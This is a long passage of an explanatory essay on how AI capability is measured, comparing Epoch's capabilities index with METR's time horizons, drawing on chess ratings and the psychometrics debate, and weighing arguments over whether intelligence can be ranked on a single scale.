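By the *Rosetta Stone* paper's estimate, capability may have risen twice as much between GPT-4 and GPT-5 as it did between GPT-3 and GPT-4, which is awkward for this view because many people found the later jump less impressive. The paper suggests that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later jump seem less impressive, or that sparse data made the early estimates unreliable. Lewis has a simpler explanation, that the size of these steps was never tied to how impressive they seem.

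### The same years on two axes

Epoch's dataset for *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists both ECI scores and METR's results on its older task suite, so readers can follow the same models on both axes. The two organisations did not always test a model at the same reasoning setting.

| Model | Released | ECI | Average score on METR's tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 36% | 5 min |
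| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.2 | 49% | 22 min |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 56% | 39 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 | 65% | 91 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 70% | 137 min |

From GPT-4 to o1-preview, the ECI rose by 9.4 points and the score on METR's tasks by 13 percentage points. From o1 to GPT-5, the ECI rose by 7.7 points and the score by 14 percentage points. The two steps are roughly similar in size on these measures, but METR's time horizon grew by 17 minutes in the first and 98 minutes in the second.

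METR's formula is the same logistic equation as Epoch's, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability. Every model attempts the whole suite, so its overall score almost determines its fitted horizon. Lewis finds that each additional 6 percentage points of score correspond to about one doubling of the horizon. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5 in the table, the figure is about 7 points. A chart of METR's raw scores therefore looks much like a chart of the ECI, and the exponential appears only when the scores are converted into time.

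Epoch AI observed when it launched the index that a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months, which is the recent rate on METR's chart. A commenter on Lewis's post concluded that the two charts show the same thing in different units. If so, comparing them can't settle whether capability is growing linearly or exponentially.

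Treating the horizon as proportional to capability has the strange consequence that the update from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 was a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes (METR's January table had 320) and Opus 4.6 one of 719, a gain of 426 minutes. Any steady exponential leads to similar comparisons, because if the horizon doubles every four months, the latest four months always add as much as all earlier history.

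Lewis admits that this comparison may be unfair. Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend, the estimate of its horizon is very uncertain, and on the 80% horizon its gain is only about 40% of all earlier gains combined. But other comparisons also look odd. For example, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

Discounting every horizon by the same factor doesn't help either. If real work were ten times harder for AI systems than METR's tasks, and we divided every horizon by ten to account for this, Opus 4.5 would have a horizon of 29 minutes and Opus 4.6 a horizon of 72 minutes. The last step would still be larger than all the earlier gains combined. Only a nonlinear transformation of the axis, such as taking logarithms, removes this oddity.

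Lewis suspects that the exponential growth in AI time horizons mainly reflects how long people take on harder tasks. The time a person needs seems to grow exponentially with a task's difficulty, and a more able person needs a constant fraction of the time a less able person does. For example, METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as its hired testers on tasks from maintaining METR's code, but hardly anyone would call them ten times as capable. If human time works this way, then an AI system's time horizon will grow exponentially when the difficulty of the tasks it can do rises steadily.

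Test scores may instead understate the gains. A book consists of chapters and a chapter of pages, so a writer who moves up a level takes on several times as much work, and perhaps achieves several times as much. Lewis accepts that the numbers fit both readings and that choosing between them is partly a matter of taste.

### Chess ratings, where the steps are real

Chess players have a scale whose steps mean the same thing at every level. In the Elo rating system, someone who is 100 points stronger than her opponent should win about 64% of the time, whether the two are beginners or masters. (The system usually counts a draw as half a win.) If player A has rating $R_A$, define her strength as $s_A = 10^{R_A/400}$. The odds that she beats player B are then

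$$\frac{P(\text{A wins})}{P(\text{B wins})} = \frac{s_A}{s_B}.$$

Strength in this sense is measured on a ratio scale. A player with zero strength always loses, and a player who doubles her strength, a gain of about 120 rating points, doubles her odds against every opponent. The scale can also be tested. If Ann's odds of beating Ben are three to one, and Ben's odds of beating Carl are three to one, then Ann's odds of beating Carl should be nine to one. Chess organisations replaced the curve behind the ratings after weaker players won more often than the old curve predicted.

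This works because being good at chess is almost the same thing as winning at chess. Even in chess, the two aren't identical. The best programs will never lose to a person, so their odds of winning are unlimited, but Lewis doubts that this makes them infinitely better at chess. They win partly because people sooner or later make a clear mistake and the programs don't.

The arithmetic also applies to tests if each question is treated as an opponent. A student who gets 60% of the answers right on a mathematics test has odds of 3 to 2 against the test, and one who gets 40% has odds of 2 to 3. The first student is therefore 2.25 times as strong in terms of the odds of answering such questions correctly, but it would be absurd to say that the first student is 2.25 times as good at mathematics.

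Most work is done without an opponent, and a rating based on wins can exaggerate or hide differences in the work itself. Lewis imagines Alice, who is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences as small as 1% will nearly always hire Alice. An employer who can detect only differences of 50% or more will choose almost at random. Alice's rating as a job applicant is far above Bob's in the first case and about equal to his in the second, though their productivity hasn't changed. Similarly, an AI system that beats another in 999 coding contests out of 1,000 may write only slightly better code.

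### The older quarrel over mental tests

Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone tested language models. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, Michell (2008) argues that researchers in mental testing assume abilities are quantities without seriously testing the assumption. The levels of a quantity must add together as well as have an order, as when the lengths of two rods laid end to end make a third length. According to Michell, no psychological theory explains what would make one question require exactly twice the ability of another.

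*Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997) distinguishes the scientific task of showing that an attribute is quantitative from the instrumental task of building procedures to measure it. Epoch and METR have done careful work on the instrumental task, but whether capability is quantitative is still an open question.

Michell considers a perfect test, with no luck or lapses, on which each test-taker passes every question below a certain difficulty and fails every question above it. The results would rank the test-takers and the questions but would not show how far apart they are. In a logistic model, those distances come from how gradually the chance of success falls as questions get harder, and Michell regards that gradual fall as error. If he is right, eliminating error from a test would also eliminate the information about distances, whereas in other sciences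 reducing error improves measurement.

Lewis isn't sure that he is right. The fading may be a real feature of ability, and if so, a question that a model passes 70% of the time is more informative than one it always passes. METR's measure is also less exposed to this problem than Epoch's, because human working times set the spacing of the tasks independently of how models perform. A model that passed every task that takes humans up to two hours, and none that takes longer, would still have a two-hour horizon.

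Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, answer an earlier version of Michell's charge. They grant that it is a reasonable objection to older test theory. But they argue that item response models make testable predictions, and that researchers regularly reject models that don't fit. Testing a model's fit checks the assumption that the attribute is quantitative only in combination with other assumptions, such as the shape of the curve, but Borsboom and Mellenbergh regard this as normal in science. They also point out that the Rasch model, a simple item response model in which all questions have equally steep curves, has the additive structure Michell asks for.

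In his reply, *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, Michell said that he was criticizing psychometricians, not their models. In 2008 he added that a good fit proves little when test designers throw out the questions that fit badly. He proposed testing instead whether an abler person is more likely to answer a harder question correctly than a less able person is to answer an easier one. The order of the people by ability and the questions by difficulty can't predict the result, so a consistent pattern across many such comparisons would be evidence that ability is a quantity.

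Borsboom and Mellenbergh's defence is sound within its limits, but it supports the ECI less than it supports a well-designed exam. Epoch's benchmarks differ in steepness, so the ECI isn't a Rasch model. Its data are also sparse, with about 200 AI models, 50 benchmarks and many missing results. Fitting the data is a demanding test of a statistical model only if the data could have rejected it, and here two quite different curves fit equally well.

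School testing is the closest parallel. Examiners sometimes link tests for different ages into one scale to follow children's progress. Depending on the statistical method, that progress seems to speed up or slow down as the children get older, and there is little evidence for which is right.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The choice of scale matters most in the dispute over whether AI progress accelerated in 2024. Epoch AI took the 17 models that had set a new high on its index between December 2021 and December 2025 and fitted two connected straight lines to them. In the best fit, the slope rises on 8 April 2024 from 8.3 points a year to 15.5, a 1.85-fold increase with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1. When Epoch resampled the data 2,000 times, the two-part line did better than a single straight line in 80% to 90% of the samples, depending on the criterion. On METR's horizon, the acceleration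 was smaller, at 40%, and came in October 2024.

Epoch's follow-up, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), compares eight kinds of curve by how well each predicts results that weren't used to fit it. It uses four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code. Progress accelerated on the first three. Two separate lines described the trend best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

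WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests this is because the benchmark allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Epoch also has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect an acceleration reliably. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically, so Epoch warns that their speed-up may not extend to other kinds of task.

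Lewis offers another explanation. Benchmark designers write tests to suit the models of their day, and since 2024 they have produced many tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. He finds that benchmarks released since then are on average about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, so they separate models of similar capability more sharply.

Steeper tests can make steady progress look like acceleration if the analyst doesn't fully allow for their steepness. Suppose capability rises by one unit every year, and each unit raises the log-odds of success by 0.5 on easy tasks and by 1 on hard ones. An analyst who assumes a slope of 0.75 for all the tasks will estimate progress at 0.67 units a year while models are working through the easy tasks and at 1.33 once they reach the hard ones, so the estimated rate doubles while the true rate stays the same.

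This could have happened on METR's suite. Its raw scores bend at about 25%, roughly where models have solved the very short tasks and start to solve the longer ones. Long tasks are likely to separate models more sharply because they consist of many steps. If one model gets each step right 98% of the time and another 99%, the first completes a 100-step task 13% of the time and the second 37%.

Epoch estimates a separate steepness for every benchmark, so in principle the ECI corrects for this. But Lewis worries that the meaning of the index has shifted. If most of the hard tests are now reasoning tests, "general capability" at the top of the scale increasingly means reasoning, and reasoning models will pull far ahead on it. WeirdML is the only measure that doesn't combine older and newer benchmarks, and it is also the only one without a bend.

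He calls his own case "far from conclusive". Benchmarks could have become steeper and the statistical model could still have corrected for it properly. Older benchmarks might also look shallow only because most of the AI models tested on them scored near the top. A useful test would be to score each AI model using only benchmarks that existed before it. In a reply to a reader, Lewis guessed that scoring models this way would shrink the acceleration only mildly.

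Epoch's work is good evidence that the published numbers rose faster after 2024. Its cross-checks are weaker evidence that capability also rose faster, because three of them share the feature that Lewis suspects. Even if Lewis is right, the newer slope is the better guide for forecasting the next score, because future models will face the hard, steep tests rather than the easy ones from before 2024.

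### What doesn't depend on equal steps

One commenter told Lewis that basically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with him. The disagreement is about how much it matters.

None of Lewis's objections changes the order of the models. If one model beats another across many benchmarks, it is probably better, whatever the distance between them. People can also compare some distances roughly. In Lewis's example, the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is clearly wider than the one between Iceland and the United States, though nobody has a unit for it. By the same sort of judgement, he accepts that capability is closer to linear in the ECI than in the ECI raised to the power of 250, but he doesn't think this makes it linear in the ECI.

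Researchers may develop better scales of capability. Early thermometers disagreed between their fixed points because mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, and physicists took a long time to arrive at a common scale, refining their theories and instruments in light of each other. AI researchers have some advantages over psychologists, since they can test the same system repeatedly without fatigue affecting the results. But they have no equivalent of the freezing and boiling points of water to calibrate against.

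Employers also pay for work by the hour, so a task that takes a professional two hours is worth about twice as much as a one-hour task, and a doubled horizon might mean roughly doubled usefulness. This is the best argument for using METR's hours directly as a measure of capability, but the evidence supports it only loosely. As horizons rose from about one hour to about five, the measured effect of AI on software engineers in METR's studies went from a slowdown of about 20% to a speedup of about 20%, though the later result has many caveats.

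Lewis thinks money is the least bad measure, because economic claims are about money. But it isn't safe to extrapolate either. A reader of his post points out that, on the current trend, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

Finally, a forecaster can predict a score without knowing how the score relates to capability. Suppose a time horizon has grown from 3 hours to 12 in eight months. If it keeps doubling every four months, it will reach a working month of 167 hours in about 15 months. If it keeps adding nine hours every eight months, that will take more than eleven years. Past horizons can help decide between these curves, and METR's record since 2019 clearly favours doubling. The forecaster doesn't need to decide whether hours or their logarithm is the true measure of capability, because 167 hours marks the same horizon on either axis.

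That is enough to forecast when METR will measure a 167-hour horizon. Getting from that forecast to a date for AGI is a separate step, and Lewis observes that extrapolating to a threshold can hide it.

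## Whether minds can be ranked on a single line

A forecaster who marks "human-level" on a capability chart assumes that people and AI systems belong on the same axis. This is harmless for a single test, because a person and a program can answer the same questions. But the label usually refers to intelligence in general, and some critics deny that minds can be ranked in any general order, let alone placed on a scale with equal steps. Much of the argument concerns a drawing that predates the current capability curves.

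### Three versions of the staircase

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences, describes two diagrams from his lectures. The first is a line from "village idiot" to Einstein, which is how intelligence looks in everyday life. The second is a line that starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, followed by the village idiot and Einstein close together, and continues far to the right.

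Yudkowsky's diagram of intelligence puts the village idiot and Einstein close together because their brains are anatomically similar. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and their brains differ much less from each other than from a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky wanted to show how much room there might be above Einstein. When he presented the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

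The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the comparison to make a claim about timing. In a TED talk that the Cambridge research centre CSER quotes, he says AI will reach the level of a mouse after many years of hard work, a chimpanzee after many more, and the village idiot after more still, then surpass the physicist Ed Witten a few moments later. He compares AI to a train that doesn't stop at "humanville station".

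Tim Urban's *The AI Revolution* (2015), an essay on the blog Wait But Why, popularised the idea by picturing it as a staircase. In a passage that Mike Industries (2016) reproduces, Urban asks readers to imagine a machine two steps above humans, which is as far above us as we are above chimpanzees. He suggests that we couldn't grasp what this machine does even if it tried to explain, just as a chimpanzee can't grasp that anyone could build a skyscraper. The passage is about this gap in understanding, not about when such a machine will exist.

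More recently, Urban added a "you are here" dot to his graph. Steven Byrnes, commenting on Expertium's post against such graphs, said he disliked the dot, although he thinks people can learn something useful from the graphs. The dot makes the staircase look like a measurement that nobody has made, rather than an illustration of a possibility.

### How wide the human step is

Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) explains what the diagram would mean for forecasts. If Yudkowsky's spacing is right, AI could move from the level of an ordinary person to Einstein's far faster than it passed through the earlier stages. Someone who expects AI to reach the level of a mouse in 2020, a chimpanzee in 2030 and an ordinary person in 2040 could then see it reach Einstein's level well before 2050. Slow progress through the animal levels would give little warning of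 this speedup.

The history of game-playing programs suggests that machines can take decades to cross the range of human ability. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* reports that chess programs took roughly forty years to go from an Elo rating of 1300, a weak amateur's, to 2800, a world champion's. Go programs needed about 25 years to cover most of the human range. A checkers program could challenge a respectable amateur in 1952, but no program beat one of the best players in history until 1994. Most of these examples are board games, as AI Impacts acknowledges, and progress elsewhere may be faster.

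Yudkowsky has since agreed that he underestimated the distance. He added that AI crossed it in about five years, less than 7% of the field's 75-year history.

His argument from anatomy is also weaker than it looks. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* rejects the inference from similar brains to a narrow range of human ability. People vary partly because harmful mutations keep arising, and breaking a random part of a machine can make it much worse even if the machine was very hard to design. Its extreme example is a brain-dead person, whose brain often has much the same structure as anyone else's. Nobody would conclude from this similarity that it is easy to get from an AI at that person's level to one at the level of a healthy adult.

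Part of the disagreement arises because the diagrams have no stated measure of distance. If distance means difference in brain design, Einstein and the village idiot are close together. But a reader of Yudkowsky's essay on Overcoming Bias noted that a mouse also has a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so by that standard Einstein is close to the mouse too. If distance means years of engineering, a chess beginner and a chess champion are decades apart.

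All these versions of the line still rank the mouse below the chimpanzee and the chimpanzee below the person. A more radical objection is that no such order exists.

### The case against the linear model

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make this objection in detail in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They argue against what they call the linear model of intelligence, the assumption that we can rank all intelligent beings, at least roughly, on one line from less to more intelligent. "Linear" refers to the ranking, not the speed of progress. A forecaster who expects intelligence to grow exponentially also needs the linear model, because without a ranking there is nothing to plot on the vertical axis.

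Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* has been read as using this linear model. He places the AI systems of 2014 far below the human baseline and expects later ones to match a person, then humanity as a whole. He knows that bats interpret sonar better than people do and that calculators are better at arithmetic. On the linear model, both still rank below humans because they can do so little else.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel begin their own case by defining intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. On this definition, a mind's intelligence is more general the more kinds of goal and environment it can cope with. They conclude that intelligence has a great many dimensions, because there are a great many possible goals and environments and a mind may do well with some and badly with others.

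The central premise of the argument against a single ranking is that there is no privileged list of goals and environments, or way to weight them. We could list task types, weight them, test a system on all of them and calculate a total score of, say, 3.56. But another list with other weights would be about as plausible and could give a very different result, so any single score is one arbitrary composite among many.

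A simple example shows how this works. Suppose there are only two abilities, each scored out of ten. Mind A scores 9 on the first and 2 on the second, while mind B scores 4 and 6. If the first ability has weight $w$ and the second has weight $1-w$, the totals are

$$\text{A}: 9w + 2(1-w) = 2 + 7w, \qquad \text{B}: 4w + 6(1-w) = 6 - 2w.$$

The totals are equal when $w = 4/9$. A is ahead when $w$ is higher, and B is ahead when it is lower. Two examiners can therefore rank A and B differently without either making a mistake. One who counts both abilities equally ranks A first, by 5.5 to 5, while one who counts the second ability twice as heavily as the first ranks B first, by 5.3 to 4.3.

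If all these performances had a common cause, a real quantity of general intelligence inside the mind, we might be able to use it to settle the weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such a quantity exists. Seeing the shapes of objects in a cluttered room and grasping something with five fingers both take very complex processing, but it isn't clear why either should depend on the same quantity as solving verbal puzzles. They also don't think an IQ test would measure such a quantity in a machine. Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, but this doesn't establish that human-level AGI has arrived.

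They also ask why humans should be the standard. Apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, so AGI could be defined by the ape instead. People have very limited working memories and are slow at arithmetic, and nearly all our plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space. Judging a chess program by how well it finds its way to city hall is as fair as judging people by how well they communicate by echolocation, as dolphins do.

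The premise about weights is hard to deny if a scale must cover all possible goals in all possible environments, but most forecasters don't need a scale that broad. An employer, for instance, can weight abilities by what she would pay for them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for this, since they say general intelligence is always relative to the goals and environments of interest. The employer's scale then measures usefulness to her, so a hospital and a software company could give different dates for when the same AI system matches a person.

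Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument shows that some pairs of minds, such as A and B, have no fixed order, but not that this is true of every pair. They themselves say that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

### Strange intelligence and savant systems

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who uses the term "savant systems" for AI systems that far exceed people at some tasks and fall well short of them at others. Her examples include chatbots such as ChatGPT, which handle too many topics to count as narrow AI but aren't superintelligent either, because they have failings that most adults don't.

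Schneider uses "strict AGI" for a system indistinguishable from a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks. A savant system might never pass through that stage, because it would have to lose some abilities as well as gain others to become humanlike. Schneider warns that superintelligence may surprise anyone who expects AI to behave just like a person first.

A defender of the linear model can accept all this and reply that an AI system could match people overall with a very different mixture of strengths, just as hikers can reach a summit by different paths and still all pass the three-quarter mark. Chilson and Schwitzgebel answer that intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

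They prefer the term "strange intelligence". An intelligence is stranger the less it resembles ours, in what it does or how it does it. A dog's intelligence is fairly familiar and an octopus's less so. AI is the strangest of the three, since it doesn't need to eat and shares no evolutionary history with us.

A strange intelligence can fail where we would least expect it. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image classifier mislabels it. Critics have taken such errors as proof that the classifier understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare them to optical illusions, which fool nearly everyone without casting doubt on human intelligence. On their view, neither one bizarre mistake nor one brilliant exam result is enough to show whether a system has general intelligence.

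They also predict that people will probably keep some advantages over machines for as long as the two have different architectures. This may be true, but it doesn't follow from intelligence having many dimensions. A system could work in strange ways and still do better than us on every dimension. Whether that happens depends on how the abilities of future systems develop.

The mathematician Terence Tao thinks the space of cognitive tasks has an extremely large number of dimensions. He considers a popular two-dimensional picture of human and AI abilities better than a single line but still a great oversimplification. AI tools now beat human experts in many directions, he writes, but these are still sparse in so large a space. Human ability is also uneven, so drawing it as a neat disk, with AI as the only spiky shape, is misleading.

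Tao adds that a team can achieve far more than any of its members, especially when their strengths differ. In the example above, A and B could each do the work they are better at, and together they would score 9 and 6. A ranking of individual minds leaves this out, so an employer who used one to choose between A and B could overlook that the best choice may be to hire both.

### Examples of failure that went out of date

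Expertium, the LessWrong writer who wants people to stop making these graphs, argued from particular failures. In 2025 he asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a text of exactly 269 words and got 401. The same model could write code and speak dozens of languages, but according to his post it struggled to play Pokémon, mixed up characters' names and ages in a long story, and couldn't order a pizza. He couldn't imagine any upbringing that would produce a person with that mix of abilities.

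At least two of his examples soon proved wrong. Gemini had already finished Pokémon, though it took hundreds of hours, and he corrected the post. A commenter, sam b, gave the 269-word task to OpenAI's o3, which got it right.

Other commenters questioned whether the tests were fair. Roger Dearnaley suggested trying to speak for exactly 269 words without counting, while saying something interesting. Language models process text in chunks that don't always match words, so he thought the closest human equivalent would be to stop after 269 words beginning with T. Another reader, bhauth, objected that "AI" isn't one thing. A chatbot that can't predict what a piece of JavaScript will do may succeed once it can run the code.

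Expertium replied that he had never thought the word-count task was especially hard. He was struck by how sharp the boundary was between what a model could and couldn't do, and he expected AI to soon be superhuman at group theory but only moderately good at ordering pizza. Richard Kennaway asked how long it would be before AI was vastly beyond human experts at one task and "merely far above them" at the other.

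By the end of the exchange, sam b granted that a single number describes today's models badly. But he expected AI to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything within five years, in which case the simple graph would be right about what matters. Expertium replied that a one-dimensional scale would be a poor description even then.

The failures that have been fixed support sam b's position, but how strongly depends on what replaces them. If each new model has fewer weaknesses relative to people than the last, AI may eventually have none. If old weaknesses disappear while new ones turn up in harder work, AI could become much more useful without ever overtaking people at everything. Retesting old failures can't distinguish between these possibilities, so researchers would need a broad set of tasks chosen without regard to what current models do badly.

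### Animals that don't form a line

The ranking of animals below humans gets less attention, because it seems obvious that a chimpanzee is cleverer than a mouse. In an earlier essay that The New Atlantis quotes at length, the technology writer Kevin Kelly asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them a squirrel, an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla. He says there is no scientific evidence for such an order. Zoologists instead have many different measures of many kinds of cognition.

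Different measures often give different rankings. Dogs are very good at reading human gestures and tones of voice, and according to The New Atlantis, chimpanzees can't match them. Chimpanzees and some crows use tools extensively, but dogs don't. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) reports that crows and their relatives seem to solve problems about as well as chimpanzees, although a single ranking would normally put birds some way below apes.

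Even ranking humans above chimpanzees isn't straightforward. Raphael Roche, one of Expertium's commenters, imagines an athletic man and an ordinary chimpanzee crossing a forest through the treetops. The chimpanzee has stronger arms, but Roche bets that it would also be better at choosing a route and judging which branches to avoid, which are cognitive tasks. He has also read that bees can count to four or five, higher than some mammals or very young children, but this alone doesn't seem enough to rank a bee above a toddler.

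If we don't count the built-in skills of bats and pigeons as intelligence, as a defender might propose, consistency requires us to exclude much of human cognition as well, including abilities that engineers have found very hard to reproduce. Pothos and Widdows wouldn't call an individual pigeon intelligent for finding its way home from more than 100 km away, because nearly every pigeon can do the same. They treat such skills as the intelligence of a species, which evolution has produced. But nearly every person can see and walk, so the same reasoning would exclude those abilities in people.

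Psychologists who study behaviour across species have already argued about whether minds can be ranked on a single line. In 1969 William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell published a paper on the *scala naturae*, or ladder of nature, the ancient idea that living things form a series from lowest to highest with humans near the top. They complained that researchers still compared a few convenient animals, such as a fish, a rat, a cat and a monkey, as if these were successive stages in the evolution of intelligence.

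Evolution produced a branching tree. Monkeys didn't descend from cats, or cats from rats. All three have been evolving for the same length of time since their last common ancestor, each under different pressures. Lining up living animals from rat to cat to monkey therefore doesn't show how intelligence developed. Researchers can still compare species on a particular ability, or trace how an ability changed along one line of descent.

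This also undermines the staircase as a timetable for AI. Bostrom places the mouse and the chimpanzee on the way to human intelligence, but neither animal is an earlier version of a human being, and AI developers don't need to follow that route. Language models could write passable essays before any robot could move through a cluttered room as well as a mouse, so they didn't have to reach "mouse-level AI" first.

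### The impossibility of large machines

The best-known defence of talk about superhuman intelligence is a parody, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, which Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues published on 1 April 2017. It offers seven mock proofs that no machine could ever be larger than a person. One is that "human-level largeness" has no clear meaning, since it could refer to the average person's height, volume or weight. According to this proof, there are infinitely many ways to measure size, so any machine will be larger than people on some measures and smaller on others, and predictions of larger machines are too ill-defined to be true or false.

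Size has several dimensions, yet "larger than humans" still means something. A cargo ship is larger than a person by any of the usual measures, because it is taller, wider, longer and heavier. The parody therefore refutes Kelly's explicit inference that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions.

The parody doesn't identify a point at which largeness becomes human-level. A lamp post, an example from one of its footnotes, is taller than a person but much thinner. If engineers gradually enlarged a lamp post into a ship, it would at some stage go from being larger than a person in some ways to being larger overall, but they couldn't measure exactly when it had become as large as a person.

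Size is also an easy case because it has few dimensions, and for solid objects they are closely connected. An object that doubles in height, width and depth has eight times the volume and usually about eight times the weight. It is less obvious that an AI system's abilities are connected in this way, so that it must get better at ordering pizza when it gets better at group theory.

AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* accepts that intelligence has many sides and proposes to define AGI as the point at which we can no longer find ways AI is less capable than people. The exact moment may be hard to identify, just as nobody can name the day a growing child becomes smarter than a chimpanzee, but it still comes. A reader replied that very capable AI systems will still do some things that look incredibly stupid and harm their own plans. They may learn to work around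 their weaknesses, as people avoid what they are bad at, but they will run into them anyway when they attempt something really big.

### Abilities that rise together

Another defence of a single scale compares intelligence to physical fitness. Fitness isn't a single quantity, since one athlete may be the better sprinter and another the better high jumper. But people who are good at one sport tend to be good at others, and it is sensible to say that a professional footballer is fitter than most office workers. If mental abilities are also correlated, a single number can usefully summarise them.

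In people they do. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that every test of mental ability draws on one general factor as well as on skills specific to that test. In symbols, the score of person $i$ on test $j$ is

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j\, g_i + s_{ij},$$

where $g_i$ is the person's general ability, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the test depends on it, and $s_{ij}$ is the specific part. Other psychologists preferred a list of separate abilities, and later theories combined the two views in a hierarchy. Pothos and Widdows note that scores on such tests predict academic success, job performance and even how long people live.

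This is a serious answer to the objection that all weightings are arbitrary. The correlations between tests determine the values of $\lambda_j$, so nobody has to decide by taste how much each test should count. When abilities are strongly correlated, the choice of weights also has little effect on the total. Suppose one examiner counts the first of two abilities three times as heavily as the second, and another examiner does the reverse. If the abilities have the same spread and a correlation of 0.9, the examiners' totals have a correlation of 0.97. If the abilities were uncorrelated, that figure would be 0.6.

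AI models show a similar pattern. The statistical model behind Epoch's index uses only one capability number for each AI model, yet it accounts for about 86% of the variation in benchmark scores, partly because some benchmarks are harder than others for every model. One reason to expect this pattern is that new models usually have more computing power and data behind them, which helps with many tasks at once. Another is that developers have an incentive to work on a system's weakest parts, where they can gain more than by improving its strengths further.

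A factor found within one group needn't apply to another. Running and swimming ability may go together among people, and perhaps among dogs, but this gives us no way to rank a swimmer against a greyhound for general fitness. Similarly, finding one factor among people and another among AI models doesn't give us a scale for both. A person who can pass a law exam can almost certainly count the words in a paragraph, so an examiner can infer the second skill from the first. But that inference is based on experience with people, and it may not hold for an AI model.

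In *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. Tests designed for people also rest on unstated assumptions, for instance that the person taking them hasn't memorised large parts of the internet. Mitchell overstates the contrast if she means that AI models' abilities are unrelated, since Epoch's data show that they are correlated across models. But she is right that an AI system's score on a human test doesn't support the wider conclusions we would draw about a person with the same score.

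### People and chimpanzees

On the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer no to the question *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?* They add that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, yet humans "blow chimpanzees out of the water". Artificial superintelligence could likewise have limitations and still far surpass us.

People can rank above chimpanzees without being better at everything. According to AGI Friday, chimpanzees may beat us at a few specific tasks, but this stopped mattering long ago. People can irrigate deserts and eradicate diseases, and chimpanzees survive because we let them. The comparison is about what a species can do to the world, and the gap there is so wide that no reasonable weighting of individual tasks would reverse the ranking.

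The gap between chimpanzee and human on the staircase, however, may reflect thousands of years of accumulated knowledge as much as the brain of any one person. Pothos and Widdows attribute the most impressive human achievements to communities of knowledge, which written language makes possible. A man alone in the treetops has none of the resources that put people on the Moon. Apart from complex language, they find no essential ingredient that other animals lack entirely.

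The argument about risk depends little on whether minds can be ranked on a single line. If AI systems could by any route gain an advantage over us comparable to ours over chimpanzees, it would matter even if we remained better at some tasks. But forecasters can't use the chimpanzee comparison to set a threshold on a trend chart. We know that we are far more capable than chimpanzees, but not by how much or in what units, so we can't say how much further an AI system would need to go to be equally far beyond us.

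### Better under every weighting

In the example with two abilities, A scored 9 and 2 and B scored 4 and 6, and their order depended on the weights. A third mind, C, scores 10 and 8. C's total, $8 + 2w$, is higher than A's $2 + 7w$ and B's $6 - 2w$ for every $w$ from 0 to 1. Mathematicians say that C dominates A and B because it is better at both abilities. Two examiners will therefore both rank C first, even if they disagree completely about how much each ability matters.

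Dominance also avoids the problem of unequal steps. Stretching the scale for either ability without reordering the scores leaves C first on both, although it could change the order of A and B even with the weights fixed. A claim of dominance therefore needs only an ordinal scale for each ability, which is much easier to obtain than a common unit for all of them.

However, dominance becomes much harder to achieve as the number of abilities grows. If two minds were equally matched overall and their strengths were unrelated, the chance that the first would beat the second at all of ten abilities is 1 in 1,024. Dominance becomes likely only if abilities are correlated, or if one mind is so far ahead that its weak points are still above the other's strong ones. With Tao's enormous number of tasks, a single persistent weakness is enough to prevent dominance. A forecaster can relax the standard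 to "better at nearly everything", but then has to decide which exceptions don't matter, which brings back some of the argument about weights.

Suppose B is a person, and an AI system starts with A's scores and improves steadily until it reaches C's six years later. Its first ability rises from 9 to 10, and its second gains one point a year. If the two abilities are weighted equally, the system is ahead of the person from the start. If the first ability counts for a quarter of the total, the system matches the person after about 2.2 years, and if only the second ability counts, after four. The date at which it becomes "human-level" can therefore fall anywhere from before the start to the end of the fourth year, depending on the weights. After that, the system is better than the person at both abilities, so it is ahead whatever the weights.

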